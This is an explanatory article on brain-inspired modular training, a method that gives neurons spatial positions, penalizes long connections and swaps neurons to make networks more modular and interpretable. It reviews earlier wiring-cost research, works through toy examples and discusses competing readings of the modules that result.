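# Brain-inspired modular training: neural networks trained with neuron positions and a penalty on connection length

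## Background: modules, sparse networks and the cost of wiring

Brain-inspired modular training (BIMT) is a method of training artificial neural networks so that they tend to separate into visible parts. It gives every neuron a position in space, penalizes long connections more than short ones during training, and periodically swaps neurons' positions to shorten the wiring. Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced the method in *Seeing Is Believing* in May 2023 as an aid to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's internals how it computes its answers. The idea comes from the brain, where a long nerve fibre takes energy, space and time. Researchers were already training networks with a penalty on distance by 1992.

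### Networks, losses and penalties

The simplest network BIMT applies to is the multilayer perceptron, a stack of layers of artificial neurons. The first layer holds the input, the last holds the output, and the layers between them are called hidden layers. Each neuron after the first layer multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed activation function. The result is the neuron's activation. For example, if a neuron has inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 1, the total is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1. If its activation function replaces negative numbers with zero, its activation is 0. In a fully connected network, every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so two adjacent layers of 100 neurons each have 10,000 weights between them.

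Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. If the network answers 7 when the correct answer is 5, the squared-error loss is 4. The usual procedure, gradient descent, calculates for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats these steps thousands of times.

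Such a loss does not favour simple networks over tangled ones, so researchers add a penalty that does. The L1 penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, multiplied by a chosen strength λ, so weights of 0.5, −2 and 0.01 add 2.51λ to the loss. This penalty pulls a weight of 0.01 towards zero as strongly as a weight of 2, so a weight that does little for accuracy shrinks almost to nothing. The other common penalty, which *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* (1991) presents as a way to limit the growth of weights, uses the sum of their squares. Its pull weakens as a weight shrinks, so many small weights survive. Pruning then sets small weights to exactly zero. A threshold of 0.05 would remove the 0.01 above and leave the other two. A network is sparse if most of its weights are zero or close to it.

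### Why an ordinary network has no near and far

The order in which a diagram shows a layer's neurons is arbitrary, so the distance between two neurons in the diagram has no meaning. Suppose a hidden layer has two neurons with activations a and b, and the output is 3a − b. If the neurons swap places and keep their incoming and outgoing weights, the output becomes −b + 3a, which is the same. A layer of ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and the network computes the same function, with the same loss and L1 penalty, in all of them.

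Liu and colleagues conjecture that artificial networks are less modular than brains because of this symmetry. In a brain, the positions of neurons matter because an axon has to cross the physical distance between them. Reordering neurons cannot by itself create or destroy a module, since two groups with no connections between them have none in any order. But a penalty on connection length changes what training optimizes. Different orderings of the same network can now have different penalties. A network whose connections stay within small groups can be arranged so that its penalty is low, while a network with strong connections between all its neurons cannot.

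### Three meanings of "modular"

Arguments about BIMT depend on three properties that are all called modularity. A *structural* module is a group of neurons whose weights connect them strongly to each other and weakly to the rest of the network. A *functional* module is a group of neurons that together do one identifiable part of the task, such as detecting an object on the left side of an image. *Anatomical* modularity means that neurons with the same function also lie close together in space.

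A network can be modular in one of these senses but not in another. For example, a network made of two unconnected halves that compute the same thing has two structural modules but no division of labour. Similarly, the neurons of a left-side detector might be scattered along their layers, and reordering the neurons within each layer could bring them together without changing the network's outputs. Reordering can therefore change anatomical modularity, but not structural or functional modularity. A picture of a network shows its structure and the positions of its neurons, but finding their function requires checking what they do.

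Interpretability researchers care about modularity because a network that divides into separate parts is easier to study. If the 100 neurons in each of two adjacent layers split into two groups of 50, with no connections between the groups, the number of weights between the layers falls from 10,000 to 5,000, and a researcher can study each group separately. Researchers could also predict what the network would lose if they disabled one part. Liu and colleagues write that decomposing a network into modules may make interpretation much easier, though this will happen only if the structural modules also have separate functions.

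Ordinary training does not usually produce modules. Bullinaria (2001), in *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems*, describes it as well known that standard gradient descent leads to fully distributed processing in the hidden layer, with no spontaneous modules. Early interest in modular networks came from concern about interference between tasks and had little to do with making networks easier to understand. Di Ferdinando, Calabretta and Parisi (2000), in *Evolving Modular Architectures for Neural Networks*, explain that when a single weight serves two tasks, one task may require it to rise while the other requires it to fall, which impairs learning. The conflict disappears if each weight serves only one task.

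### The cost of wiring, from brains to trained networks

Neuroscientists have suspected since Santiago Ramón y Cajal, at the end of the nineteenth century, that pressure to save wiring shapes the nervous system. There is good evidence that it does, although brains do not keep wiring to a minimum. Raj and Chen (2011), in *The Wiring Economy Principle*, mapped the connections of 14 human brains and found that the average network had a much lower wiring cost than almost all random networks, even those with the same distribution of connection strengths and the same number of connections at each node. Algorithms built to save wiring found networks with still lower wiring costs, but these had much longer paths between regions.

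Jacobs and Jordan (1992), in *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*, brought the idea to artificial networks. They proposed that the modular organisation of the adult brain might arise during development from a simple bias towards short connections. Thirty-one years before BIMT, they gave the units positions and used gradient descent to reduce the sum of the training error and a penalty on large weights that was heavier for longer connections. Their networks tended to break tasks into subtasks, and units developed local receptive fields, meaning that each unit responded to a limited neighbourhood of inputs.

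One of the tasks was "what and where", in which a network receives a small image and must identify both the object and its position. In the usual version, each of nine patterns appears at nine positions on a five-by-five pixel grid, which makes 81 images. Nine output units indicate the object and nine others indicate its position. Di Ferdinando and colleagues object that the modules depended a good deal on the experimenters' choices, because Jacobs and Jordan fixed the locations of the units by hand, in a layout where a preference for short connections would tend to separate "what" from "where". This is a reasonable objection, because if the outputs for two tasks sit at opposite ends of a layer, a penalty on connection length will favour separate sets of hidden neurons near each end. Some of the resulting order was therefore already present in the layout.

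Two decades later, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, asked whether saving wiring could explain why modularity evolved. They used an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradient descent. A population of 1,000 networks reproduced with random mutations for 25,000 generations, and fitter networks left more offspring. The task used an artificial retina of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Each network had to detect whether both halves contained an "object", meaning any of a set of chosen patterns, and was tested on all 256 possible images. The task divides naturally because a network can process each half separately and then combine the results.

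Clune and colleagues ran two conditions 50 times each. In one, selection favoured performance alone. In the other, it also favoured a low connection cost, which was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. They kept the inputs and output fixed and placed the hidden nodes where they would minimise this sum, so a bad layout of the hidden nodes could not raise a network's cost. The cost affected selection only a quarter of the time, so that performance remained the stronger pressure.

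| Result on the retina task | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Trials with a pair of nodes that perfectly answered the left and right subproblems | 0% | 39% |
| Median share of correct answers | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Median generations to adapt when the question became "on either side?" | 65 | 3 |

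Q is Newman's modularity score, which is higher when more of the connections fall inside groups than chance would produce. The adaptation figures come from a further experiment that began with perfectly performing networks from both conditions. On this evidence, the wiring penalty made the networks more modular, better at the task and much quicker to adapt, although in 44% of the trials the best split still failed to separate left from right.

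Clune and colleagues also ran several variants that bear directly on BIMT. In one, they penalized the number of connections instead of their length, and both modularity and performance again rose significantly above the level reached by selection for performance alone. In this experiment, at least, the penalty did not need to depend on distance. In another, they shuffled the positions of the inputs so that left and right pixels no longer sat on separate sides. The modularity score Q was 0.35, which did not differ significantly from the result with the inputs in order, so the effect did not depend on a helpful layout of the kind that Di Ferdinando and colleagues had complained of. In a third variant, the network had to detect whether any four pixels were on, a task that needs information from every input and has no natural parts. The connection penalty raised the modularity score there too,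 though by less than on the retina task, so a higher score alone is poor evidence that a network's modules match the parts of its problem.

The variant that counts connections resembles common regularization methods. *Regularization Causes Modularity Causes Generalization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that L1 and L2 penalties and pruning all amount to connection costs, because most of a network's parameters are connections. The match is loose, since L1 penalizes the size of each weight, while Clune and colleagues penalized the number of connections. Still, the similarity is a reason to expect that plain L1 would achieve some of what a distance penalty does.

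Clune and colleagues also report that other researchers had failed to reproduce Jacobs and Jordan's result with different learning algorithms. They cite Bullinaria, whose experiments test the result only indirectly because they placed no neurons in space. In these simulations, evolution determined how many hidden units served the "what" task, the "where" task or both, and the outcome depended on the loss. The populations became modular with squared error and 18 hidden units, but with cross-entropy, another standard loss, they became completely non-modular and learned better. This shows how fragile the general case for modules can be, but not what effect a penalty on distance would have had.

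### What the 2023 paper claims as new

In the version of *Seeing Is Believing* published in *Entropy* in December 2023, Liu and colleagues credit evolutionary biology with the idea of a minimum connection cost and say they are the first to combine it with training by gradient descent "for interpretability". The abstract of the May preprint does not include the claim to be first. Both versions divide the method into three ingredients. They describe the L1 penalty as standard, and the dependence on connection length and the swapping of neurons as novel.

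Without the words "for interpretability" at the end, the claim would be false, because Jacobs and Jordan had already combined a distance penalty with gradient descent in 1992. Their paper was about how brains develop, so it does not contradict the narrower claim. Liu and colleagues describe earlier work on connection cost as the evolution of tiny networks, which fits the work of Clune and colleagues, whom they cite. They do not cite Jacobs and Jordan.

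In *Biologically-Inspired Spatial Neural Networks*, Wołczyk, Śmieja and colleagues (2019) gave each neuron a position in a plane and penalised each connection by the absolute value of its weight times the distance it spans, the same product BIMT uses. Gradient descent adjusted the positions along with the weights, and a second penalty kept neurons from crowding together. They trained networks to classify two sets of images at once, handwritten digits (MNIST) and items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and then split each network in two. Working back from the outputs, they assigned each neuron in the penalised layers to the task towards which its outgoing weights were larger.

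In the hardest of three arrangements, the network received one image at a time, from either set. Cutting an ordinary network reduced its average accuracy from 0.92 to 0.33, while cutting the spatial network reduced it only from 0.92 to 0.84. When the two images arrived side by side as separate inputs, cutting did not reduce the spatial network's accuracy, but the ordinary network still averaged 0.80, presumably because separate inputs already encourage separate parts. These are averages over three runs, on two tasks that have little to do with each other. The abstract nonetheless presents the clusters as a source of insight into interpretability, and the paper describes the model as a natural way to identify what each neuron is responsible for. Liu and colleagues do not cite this work either.

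Achterberg (2023) presented similar work in a talk on 1 February 2023, *Spatially-embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience*. The talk described networks that learn while occupying a three-dimensional space, with the aim of explaining features of real brains.

The length-dependent penalty was therefore not new in 2023, and at least one earlier study had used it to make networks easier to read. The swap is more likely to have been new. Jacobs and Jordan kept their units in fixed positions, Clune and colleagues calculated the best positions outright, and Wołczyk and colleagues adjusted positions by gradient descent. None of them exchanged neurons between fixed places during training. Such a step may be important, since *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025) notes that two earlier studies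 of spatially embedded networks both needed a regularization or optimization technique in addition to the connection cost before modular features emerged. Liu and colleagues also tested their method more broadly, on formulas, arithmetic, permutations, images and a small transformer. They examined what the surviving neurons computed, whereas Wołczyk and colleagues had asked only which task each neuron served.

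## How the method places neurons, prices connections and swaps positions

### Positions and lengths

In the simplest version of BIMT, the network lies in a plane. Each layer occupies a horizontal line of width A, and successive layers are a vertical distance y* apart, with the inputs at the bottom. In a layer of n neurons, neuron j is at horizontal position A × j/n. With A = 2, a layer of four neurons has positions 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and a layer of eight has half the spacing across the same width.

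The length of a connection is the sideways distance between its two neurons plus y*, the vertical distance between layers. With y* = 0.1, a connection straight up has length 0.1, and one from the first place in a layer of four to the last place in the next has length 1.6. Liu and colleagues add the two distances but note that the straight-line distance would also work. The formula in their preprint multiplies the sideways distance by A again, although the positions already include A. At A = 2, this would double every sideways distance. The published version drops the extra factor.

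Other layouts need only a different formula for distance. For images, Liu and colleagues arrange each layer as a grid, so the network occupies three dimensions. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) applied BIMT to a recurrent network, whose hidden neurons also feed into each other. They put these neurons on a 20-by-20 grid and penalized length only for the connections within it.

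The set of positions is fixed and each position holds one neuron, which prevents the trivial solution of moving all the neurons to the same point so that every sideways distance is zero. Wołczyk and colleagues let neurons move freely, so they needed their penalty on crowding to prevent this. For each pair of neurons in a layer, the penalty adds a term exp(−distance), which is 1 if the two coincide and close to 0 if they are far apart. BIMT does not need this term because swapping two neurons does not change the set of positions.

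### The loss

During training, gradient descent minimises

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (sum of length × |weight| over all connections + sum of y* × |bias| over all neurons).

The first sum in the brackets is the connection penalty. A weight of 0.5 adds 0.55λ to the loss on a connection of length 1.1, and 0.05λ on one of length 0.1. A bias adds as much as a straight connection with the same weight. The penalty pulls each weight towards zero with a strength proportional to the connection's length and, as with plain L1, independent of the weight's size. A weight settles where shrinking it slightly more would raise the prediction loss as fast as it lowers the penalty, so that rise must be eleven times as steep for a connection of length 1.1 as for one of length 0.1.

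Every connection's length includes y*, so the penalty splits into two parts. One is plain L1 with strength λ × y*. The other penalizes each weight in proportion to its sideways distance and disappears at A = 0. Multiplying A and y* by ten and dividing λ by ten leaves the penalty unchanged, so the ratio of A to y* determines the preference for short connections. Between two layers of four neurons with A = 2, the penalty on the longest connection is sixteen times that on a straight one of equal weight if y* is 0.1, but only four times if y* is 0.5.

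Raising A at a fixed λ also strengthens the overall penalty. In the same two layers, with y* = 0.1, the average penalty factor for a connection rises from 0.1 at A = 0 to 0.725 at A = 2. Comparing BIMT with plain L1 at the same λ therefore changes both the overall strength of the penalty and how it depends on distance.

Without y*, straight connections would carry no penalty. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) tried something close to this in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, which adapted BIMT to networks that play small grid games and replaced the L1 penalty with a logarithmic one. They subtracted a constant from every length, and the largest constant they tried removed the penalty on straight connections. The networks trained with that constant kept many straight connections, and the groups that stood out in the wiring corresponded poorly to groups of neurons with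 correlated activity.

Training can also lower the penalty without changing the network's layout. Suppose a hidden neuron passes positive signals on unchanged, as the common ReLU activation function does, and has an incoming connection of length 1.1 and an outgoing one of length 0.1. With both weights equal to 1, the two connections add 1.2 to the penalty. If the incoming weight falls to 0.30 and the outgoing weight rises to 3.32, the output is the same, but the connections add only 0.66. Wołczyk and colleagues suspected that training would rescale their networks' weights in this way, found signs of it in preliminary experiments, and chose a sigmoid activation function, which does not allow it. Liu and colleagues use SiLU, x/(1 + e^−x), which is close to ReLU for large inputs, so some of this rescaling probably remains possible.

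### Why gradient descent leaves long connections in place

On its own, gradient descent often cannot start to shorten the wiring by strengthening short connections as it weakens long ones. A small calculation shows why. Suppose a network has to carry a signal with strength 1 from an input to the output directly above it, and the hidden neuron that does this sits two places to the side. For simplicity, we ignore the activation function, so the strength of a route is the product of its two weights. With A = 2, y* = 0.1 and four neurons in each layer, both of the hidden neuron's connections have length 1.1. If both weights are 1, the total penalty is 2.2. An idle neuron one place to the side could do the same job through two connections of length 0.6, for a penalty of 1.2.

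To move the job gradually, training has to pass through mixtures in which each neuron carries part of the signal. At the halfway point both routes have strength 0.5, and the penalty is lowest when the weights are about 0.71. It is then 2 × 0.71 × (1.1 + 0.6), or about 2.4, which is more than at the start. Even the first small step increases the penalty. Two new weights of 0.01 carry a signal of only 0.0001, so the old route can shrink by almost nothing, while the penalty applies to both new weights in full. Gradient descent therefore pushes them back to zero. A swap avoids these mixtures because it moves the working neuron to the nearer place in one step, with its weights intact.

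Liu and colleagues point out that gradient descent can get stuck in a poor local minimum where long connections remain. In their toy regression problem, the network trained with the length penalty but without swaps kept some long connections, while the network trained with both did not. Liu, Khona and colleagues likewise expect that a network that starts out performing well with long connections would keep them if its neurons could not swap positions.

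### The swap

Every S training steps, BIMT goes through the layers and does the following in each:

1. It adds up the absolute values of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. The total is the neuron's importance score.
2. It selects the k neurons with the highest scores.
3. For each selected neuron, it calculates the connection cost that would result from exchanging it with every other neuron in the layer.
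4. It makes the exchange that lowers the cost most, or none if no exchange lowers it.

When two neurons swap positions, each keeps its bias and all its weights, so the prediction loss does not change. Inputs and outputs can move too, unless the experimenter fixes them in place, as Liu and colleagues did with image pixels. Letting neurons move partly answers the objection of Di Ferdinando and colleagues to placing units by hand. The choice of swaps is more limited in a transformer.

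Liu and colleagues give the complexity of a round of swaps as O(nkL) for L layers of n neurons, which matches the number of trial swaps. A layer of 20 neurons with k = 6 requires 114 trials, while its neurons could be ordered in about 2.4 × 10^18 ways. Each trial involves the connections of two neurons, so the amount of arithmetic grows faster than the number of trials. The swaps still add little training time in practice. Soligo and colleagues found that training took 17% longer with both the penalty and the swaps, mostly because of the penalty.

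Selecting neurons by total weight makes sense, since a neuron with tiny weights adds little to the connection penalty wherever it is. Choosing neurons with large weights also protects useful connections. Neurons start in a random order, so an important connection may be long by chance, and without swaps the penalty would weaken it. This fits the experiments of Soligo and colleagues, in which weighting the penalty by distance left networks less sparse at a given level of performance, and swaps made up for the lost sparsity, particularly under strong penalties. They suggest that swaps preserve important connections that were initially long, so a network can become sparse with less damage to its performance.

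### The settings Liu and colleagues used

For the symbolic formulas, the network learns to compute a formula's value from random inputs between −1 and 1. Liu and colleagues trained it on squared error for 20,000 steps with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.001. A swap every S = 200 steps gives about 100 rounds of swaps.

| Task | A | y* | k | S | λ (number of steps at each value) |
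|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic formulas | 2 | 0.1 | 6 | 200 | 0.001 (5,000), 0.01 (10,000), 0.001 (5,000) |
| Addition modulo 59; permutations of four objects | 2 | 0.5 | 30 | 200 | 0.1 (5,000), 1 (10,000), 0.1 (5,000) |
| Regression with a small transformer; handwritten digits | 2 | 0.5 | 30 | 200 | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 (10,000 each) |

In the first two rows, λ rises tenfold for the middle half of training and then falls back. Liu and colleagues do not explain this schedule. Plausibly, the weak penalty at the start lets the network fit the data, and the strong one then removes connections. An L1 penalty also shrinks the weights that a network needs, so the weak penalty at the end would let the remaining weights recover.

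A is 2 throughout, but the preference for short connections is much stronger in the first row than in the others because y* is smaller. The strength of the plain L1 part of the penalty, λ × y*, varies even more, peaking at 0.001 for the formulas and at 0.5 for addition and permutations. These two figures are not directly comparable because the tasks use different prediction losses, but anyone who applies BIMT to a new kind of task will probably need to search for settings again.

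### A worked example: two blocks and a ring

Ignoring biases, a network with four inputs, four outputs and eight connections of weight 1 has only two possible patterns if every neuron has exactly two connections. In one, the network splits into two separate blocks, each with two inputs fully connected to two outputs, which is as modular as a network of this size can be. In the other, the connections form a single ring through all eight neurons, so the network has no separate parts.

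Plain L1 cannot distinguish the two. With A = 0 and y* = 0.1, each connection costs 0.1, so both networks cost 0.8.

When A = 2, adjacent places are 0.5 apart (a quarter of the width). If the first block occupies places 1 and 2 of both layers and the second occupies places 3 and 4, each block has two straight connections and two that shift by one place, so its sideways distance is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The penalty for the whole network is 2 × 1 + 0.8 = 2.8. No order gives a lower penalty, because at most four of the eight connections can be straight and each of the others has to shift by at least one place.

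For the ring, input 1 connects to outputs 1 and 2, input 2 to outputs 1 and 3, input 3 to outputs 2 and 4, and input 4 to outputs 3 and 4. Two of these connections are straight and six shift by one place, which gives 6 × 0.5 + 0.8 = 3.8. This is the minimum because the ring has neurons on both sides of any vertical line between adjacent places, so it must cross each line at least twice, once in each direction. The three such lines require at least six crossings, and each crossing adds 0.5.

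| Network | Plain L1 | Sideways distance in the best order | Length-weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two blocks | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Ring | 0.8 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

If both networks fitted the data equally well, BIMT's total loss would therefore be 1.0 × λ lower for the blocks than for the ring. The ring would have the lower total loss if its prediction loss were more than 1.0 × λ below that of the blocks.

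The penalty favours short connections, and separate modules are only one way to keep connections short. Without the requirement that every neuron has two connections, a network could connect each input to the output directly above it, inputs 1, 2 and 3 also to the next output on the right, and input 2 also to output 1. Like the blocks, this network has eight connections, four straight and four that shift by one place, so its penalty is also 2.8, but it forms a single connected strip.

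### What perfect swaps would mean for the symmetry conjecture

Liu and colleagues conjecture that artificial networks lack modules because of the reordering symmetry. BIMT seems to follow directly from this conjecture, since penalizing connection length breaks the symmetry.

But suppose that the swaps always found the best order. This is an idealisation that Liu and colleagues do not discuss, but its consequence follows from their formulas. The penalty would then be

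λ × y* × (sum of |weight| + sum of |bias|) + λ × (shortest possible wiring),

where the shortest possible wiring is the smallest sum of |weight| × sideways distance that any order of the neurons can achieve. A minimum over all orders is the same whatever order the network starts in. So the symmetry would be back in full, and the penalty would still prefer the two blocks to the ring by 1.0 × λ. A penalty does not have to break the symmetry to favour modules.

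A penalty can break the symmetry between neurons in a layer without pushing the network towards separate parts. For example, it could penalize the weights of the first neuron at one strength, those of the second twice as strongly, and so on. The order of the neurons would then matter, but training would only move the most heavily used neurons to where the penalty is weakest.

Experiments by Clune and colleagues also count against symmetry as a general explanation. They computed the best positions for the hidden nodes, so renumbering those nodes could not change a network's penalty. The networks still became more modular, as they did when the penalty depended only on the number of connections. These experiments used evolution instead of gradient descent, so they do not settle what happens in ordinary training.

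A narrower version of the conjecture still holds for the usual penalties, which add up a separate contribution from each weight. If such a sum stays the same under every reordering of the neurons, it must treat all the weights between two layers alike, so it can depend on their sizes but not on how the connections are arranged. It therefore gives the blocks and the ring the same penalty, though it may still produce modules indirectly by removing connections that the task does not need. Fixed positions are an easy way around this limit, because they let the penalty remain a simple sum, which suits gradient descent. The swaps then correct for the neurons' arbitrary starting order.

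The symmetry argument is stronger when it is about location. Liu, Khona and colleagues correctly use it to explain why nothing pushes neurons in fully connected layers to develop anatomical modularity.

Swaps change only the neurons' locations, so they are also useful after training. *KAN 2.0* (2024) describes an automatic procedure that applies only the swap step to trained networks. It handles ordinary multilayer perceptrons and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a function for each connection instead of a single weight. On a set of parity tasks that each depended on only some of the inputs, the procedure revealed modules in both kinds of network. On a task of nested majority votes, it revealed them only in the Kolmogorov–Arnold network.

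### How hard it is to find the best order

BIMT searches only a limited set of swaps because, according to Liu and colleagues, trying every permutation would take far too much computation. But the best arrangement of a single layer can be found without trying them all, if the neighbouring layers are held fixed. Neurons in the same layer do not connect to each other, so a neuron's contribution to the connection penalty in a given position depends only on its own weights and the positions of neurons in the neighbouring layers. One can therefore tabulate the penalty for every neuron in every position, then assign each neuron its own position so that the total is as low as possible. This is the linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly in polynomial time. An exact solution would sometimes beat the swaps, since exchanging two neurons at a time can miss an improvement that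 requires moving three together.

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, used this approach to reorder the neurons of one trained network so that its weights matched those of another as closely as possible. With all layers but one held fixed, this problem is also a linear assignment. Their algorithm solves it for one layer after another until nothing changes, generally within seconds to a few minutes. They prove that reordering all the layers together is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers of weights, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The proof does not carry over to BIMT, because it concerns matching two networks rather than shortening the wiring of one, but it suggests that BIMT's joint problem is also much harder than the single-layer one.

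The two blocks show what can go wrong when layers are rearranged one at a time. Suppose they start interleaved, with the first block in places 1 and 3 of both layers and the second in places 2 and 4. Each block then has two straight connections and two that shift by two places, so the total cost is 4 × 1.0 + 0.8 = 4.8, which is more than the ring's lowest cost. No single exchange within either layer lowers this cost, and neither would solving the assignment problem exactly for one layer. For example, swapping the inputs in places 2 and 3 makes each block's inputs neighbours, but the outputs are still interleaved and the cost remains 4.8. The cost falls to 2.8 only when the outputs in places 2 and 3 are swapped as well. BIMT never makes this second swap because it rejects the first, which saves nothing.

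In real training the weights are unequal, which could break the tie. But in this example a swap would help only if long connections carried more weight than short ones, which the length penalty discourages. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the general limitation that layer-by-layer swaps cannot resolve tangles involving the whole network. A network may therefore have two fully separate modules and still incur a penalty for long connections.

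The best order is even harder to find for a recurrent layer. Its neurons connect to each other, so the penalty for putting one neuron in a given place depends on where the others are and can't be listed separately in a table. If the neurons sit on a line and their connections have equal weights, the task is the minimum linear arrangement problem, which is to number the nodes of a graph so that the differences between connected nodes have the smallest possible sum. Das and Needleman (2026) note in *Maximum Linear Arrangement is NP complete on Bipartite Graphs* that the minimum problem is NP-complete for graphs in general, and even for graphs whose nodes fall into two sets with connections only between the sets. Swaps can still improve a recurrent layer, but there is no practical way to tell how far a large one remains from its best order.

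### How the networks are drawn

Liu and colleagues present their results as connectivity graphs, in which each weight is a line between two neurons. The thickness of the line is proportional to the weight's absolute value divided by the largest absolute value in its layer. Positive weights are blue and negative weights are red. They draw every weight, and explain that the graphs look sparse because very thin lines are invisible to the naked eye.

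Because each weight is divided by the largest in its layer, line thickness can be compared only within a layer. A weight of 0.3 appears as a fairly thick line if the largest weight in its layer is 0.5, and almost disappears if the largest is 10. If a neuron has 100 incoming weights, each at 0.5% of the layer's maximum, none of them will be visible, but together they can have half the effect of the thickest line. Two modules with a blank space between them may therefore still depend on each other, even though no single connection between them is strong.

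Soligo and colleagues set every weight below 1% of the largest in its layer to zero, then trained the network further without the penalty while holding the removed weights at zero. In a drawing of a network pruned this way, a missing line means a missing connection. In a drawing of an unpruned network, a missing line may hide a small weight, so one has to remove the small weights and measure the loss again before relying on the drawing.

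The order of the neurons also affects how a connectivity graph looks. The two blocks of the same network look like separate bundles in an order with a length penalty of 2.8, and like a tangle in an order with a penalty of 4.8. A clear split in the graph is good evidence that no strong connection links the two sides, but a tangled graph may only mean that the swaps failed to find a better order.

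## Three readings of the modules that appear

At least three explanations are possible when a BIMT network splits into two bundles of connections. On the hidden-structure reading, the task really has two parts, which ordinary training leaves tangled together. On the sparsity reading, sparsity separated the bundles, and the neurons' positions mainly make the split easier to see. On the task-choice reading, the experimenters chose a task they knew had two parts, so the split is weak evidence about other tasks.

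All three readings can be true of the same network. Suppose a network with no activation function has to copy two inputs, x₁ and x₂, to two outputs through two hidden neurons. The obvious solution sends each input through its own neuron, with four weights of 1. The network could also compute x₁ + x₂ in one hidden neuron and x₁ − x₂ in the other. Half the sum of these two activations is x₁ and half their difference is x₂, so the outputs are the same, but every neuron now connects to every neuron in the next layer.

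Both networks have the same prediction loss, so ordinary training does not favour the direct one. Training can hide structure in the sense that someone who saw only the tangled network might not guess that the outputs are independent. But a plain L1 penalty is enough to favour the direct network here, because the absolute values of its weights add up to 4, against 6 for the tangled one, or about 5.7 after the best possible rescaling. The direct network has two separate parts only because the task has two separate parts.

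### Structure that ordinary training hides

Liu and colleagues write that BIMT produces networks that "self-reveal their structure". They expect a researcher to learn from a connectivity graph which neurons matter, what each of them does, and whether the modules work one after another or in parallel.

Liu's essay *Symbolic Regreesion?* gives this reading a more precise aim, which Liu calls structure regression. Regression means finding a function that predicts a quantity from some inputs. Symbolic regression seeks an exact formula, such as one of Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Liu considers this powerful but brittle, since most functions have no neat formula. In empirical regression, scientists choose the form of the function in advance and only tune its parameters, which is robust but limits what they can discover.

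Structure regression lies between the two. It aims to find which quantities depend on which, without finding the exact formulas. For example, if y = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃), structure regression succeeds once it establishes that y has this additive form, even if each f remains unknown. This can also be a step towards the full formula, because three functions of one variable each are easier to find than one function of three variables.

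In a network, such a sum could appear as three branches that stay separate until the last layer, which only adds them. A product x₁x₂ does not allow this, because some hidden neuron must receive both inputs. The wiring can therefore carry information about the function. Liu expects the wiring to be a more robust target than a formula because it depends only on how neurons connect, not on how each one processes its signals. The essay describes BIMT as a reasonable starting point for structure regression, but very likely not the final answer.

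Liu hopes to find the structure of the task, which is different from the structure of an existing network. A network trained with BIMT's extra penalty may solve the task differently from one trained without it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Seeing is Believing with MIT's Ziming Liu*, a 2023 podcast interview, Liu says that the algorithm a network learns for modular addition can depend on its architecture and training settings. Such differences matter little to a scientist who wants to understand a dataset, but they matter a great deal to someone who wants to know how an existing model works.

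In the interview, Liu predicts that if a task has a consistent structure, networks trained on it should show that structure for most random seeds, the numbers that fix a network's initial weights and other chance elements of training. Liu also predicts that if a task has only one subtask, the whole network is presumably a single module, because there is no reason for the network to divide. Liu therefore expects BIMT to reveal more modules in language models than in vision models, since language plausibly involves many subtasks.

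A failed result need not count against either prediction. Liu adds that if only some seeds reveal the structure, a researcher can train a hundred networks and study the most interpretable one. This is a sensible way to look for hypotheses, but consistency across seeds then no longer serves as a test. If no modules appear, one can always conclude that the task had no parts. The predictions are testable only if someone decides what parts a task has before seeing the trained network.

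### Where the sceptical readings come from

A search that included a forum and peer reviews found no published critiques devoted to BIMT. The two sceptical readings therefore combine limitations that Liu and colleagues acknowledge, doubts that reviewers raised about their paper, and hypotheses that later users tested.

Liu and colleagues list six limitations:

1. They tested BIMT on small toy problems, so it may not work on larger ones.
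2. Users have to choose the space in which the neurons lie, which may require prior knowledge of the task. Liu and colleagues add that this could be an advantage.
3. Swaps take extra computation and cannot resolve tangles that involve the whole network.
4. Connectivity graphs are useful only for small networks.
5. Simpler, more interpretable networks are generally less accurate.
6. The graphs can be quite sensitive to the random seed, although they share global features that may be enough for interpretation.

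Liu and colleagues single out scale and sensitivity as the major concerns. One of the journal's reviewers connected the two, expecting larger networks to produce a wider range of outcomes and so leave little hope of finding a typical modular structure across runs. Liu and colleagues responded with plans for future work. They might address scale by introducing a hierarchy, in which modules contain simpler modules. For sensitivity, they first want a theory of when two networks are equivalent, because without one it is hard to tell whether two different graphs show the same solution.

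Another reviewer asked for a definition of modularity and questioned whether some of the networks had modules at all. Liu and colleagues adopted graph theory's definition of structural modularity and added modularity scores. The same reviewer asked whether modules ever improve performance. Liu and colleagues explained that BIMT encourages both sparsity and modularity, so they could not tell which had reduced accuracy. They added a call to disentangle the two and to define task modularity rigorously. The overlap between sparsity and modularity also makes it hard to tell where the modules come from.

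### Sparsity with a tidy layout

A connection between two independent parts of a task does not improve accuracy, so a penalty that pulls useless weights towards zero should remove it whether it is long or short. If most of the modules arise in this way, the neuron positions and swaps mainly affect how the network looks when drawn.

An example from Liu's interview with The Cognitive Revolution fits this reading. A network that takes inputs x and y and outputs y and x has two long connections that cross. Anyone can understand this network, but Liu finds it unaesthetic, and swapping the two outputs makes both connections straight. Liu said that for some tasks, swapping did little more than make the pictures look better.

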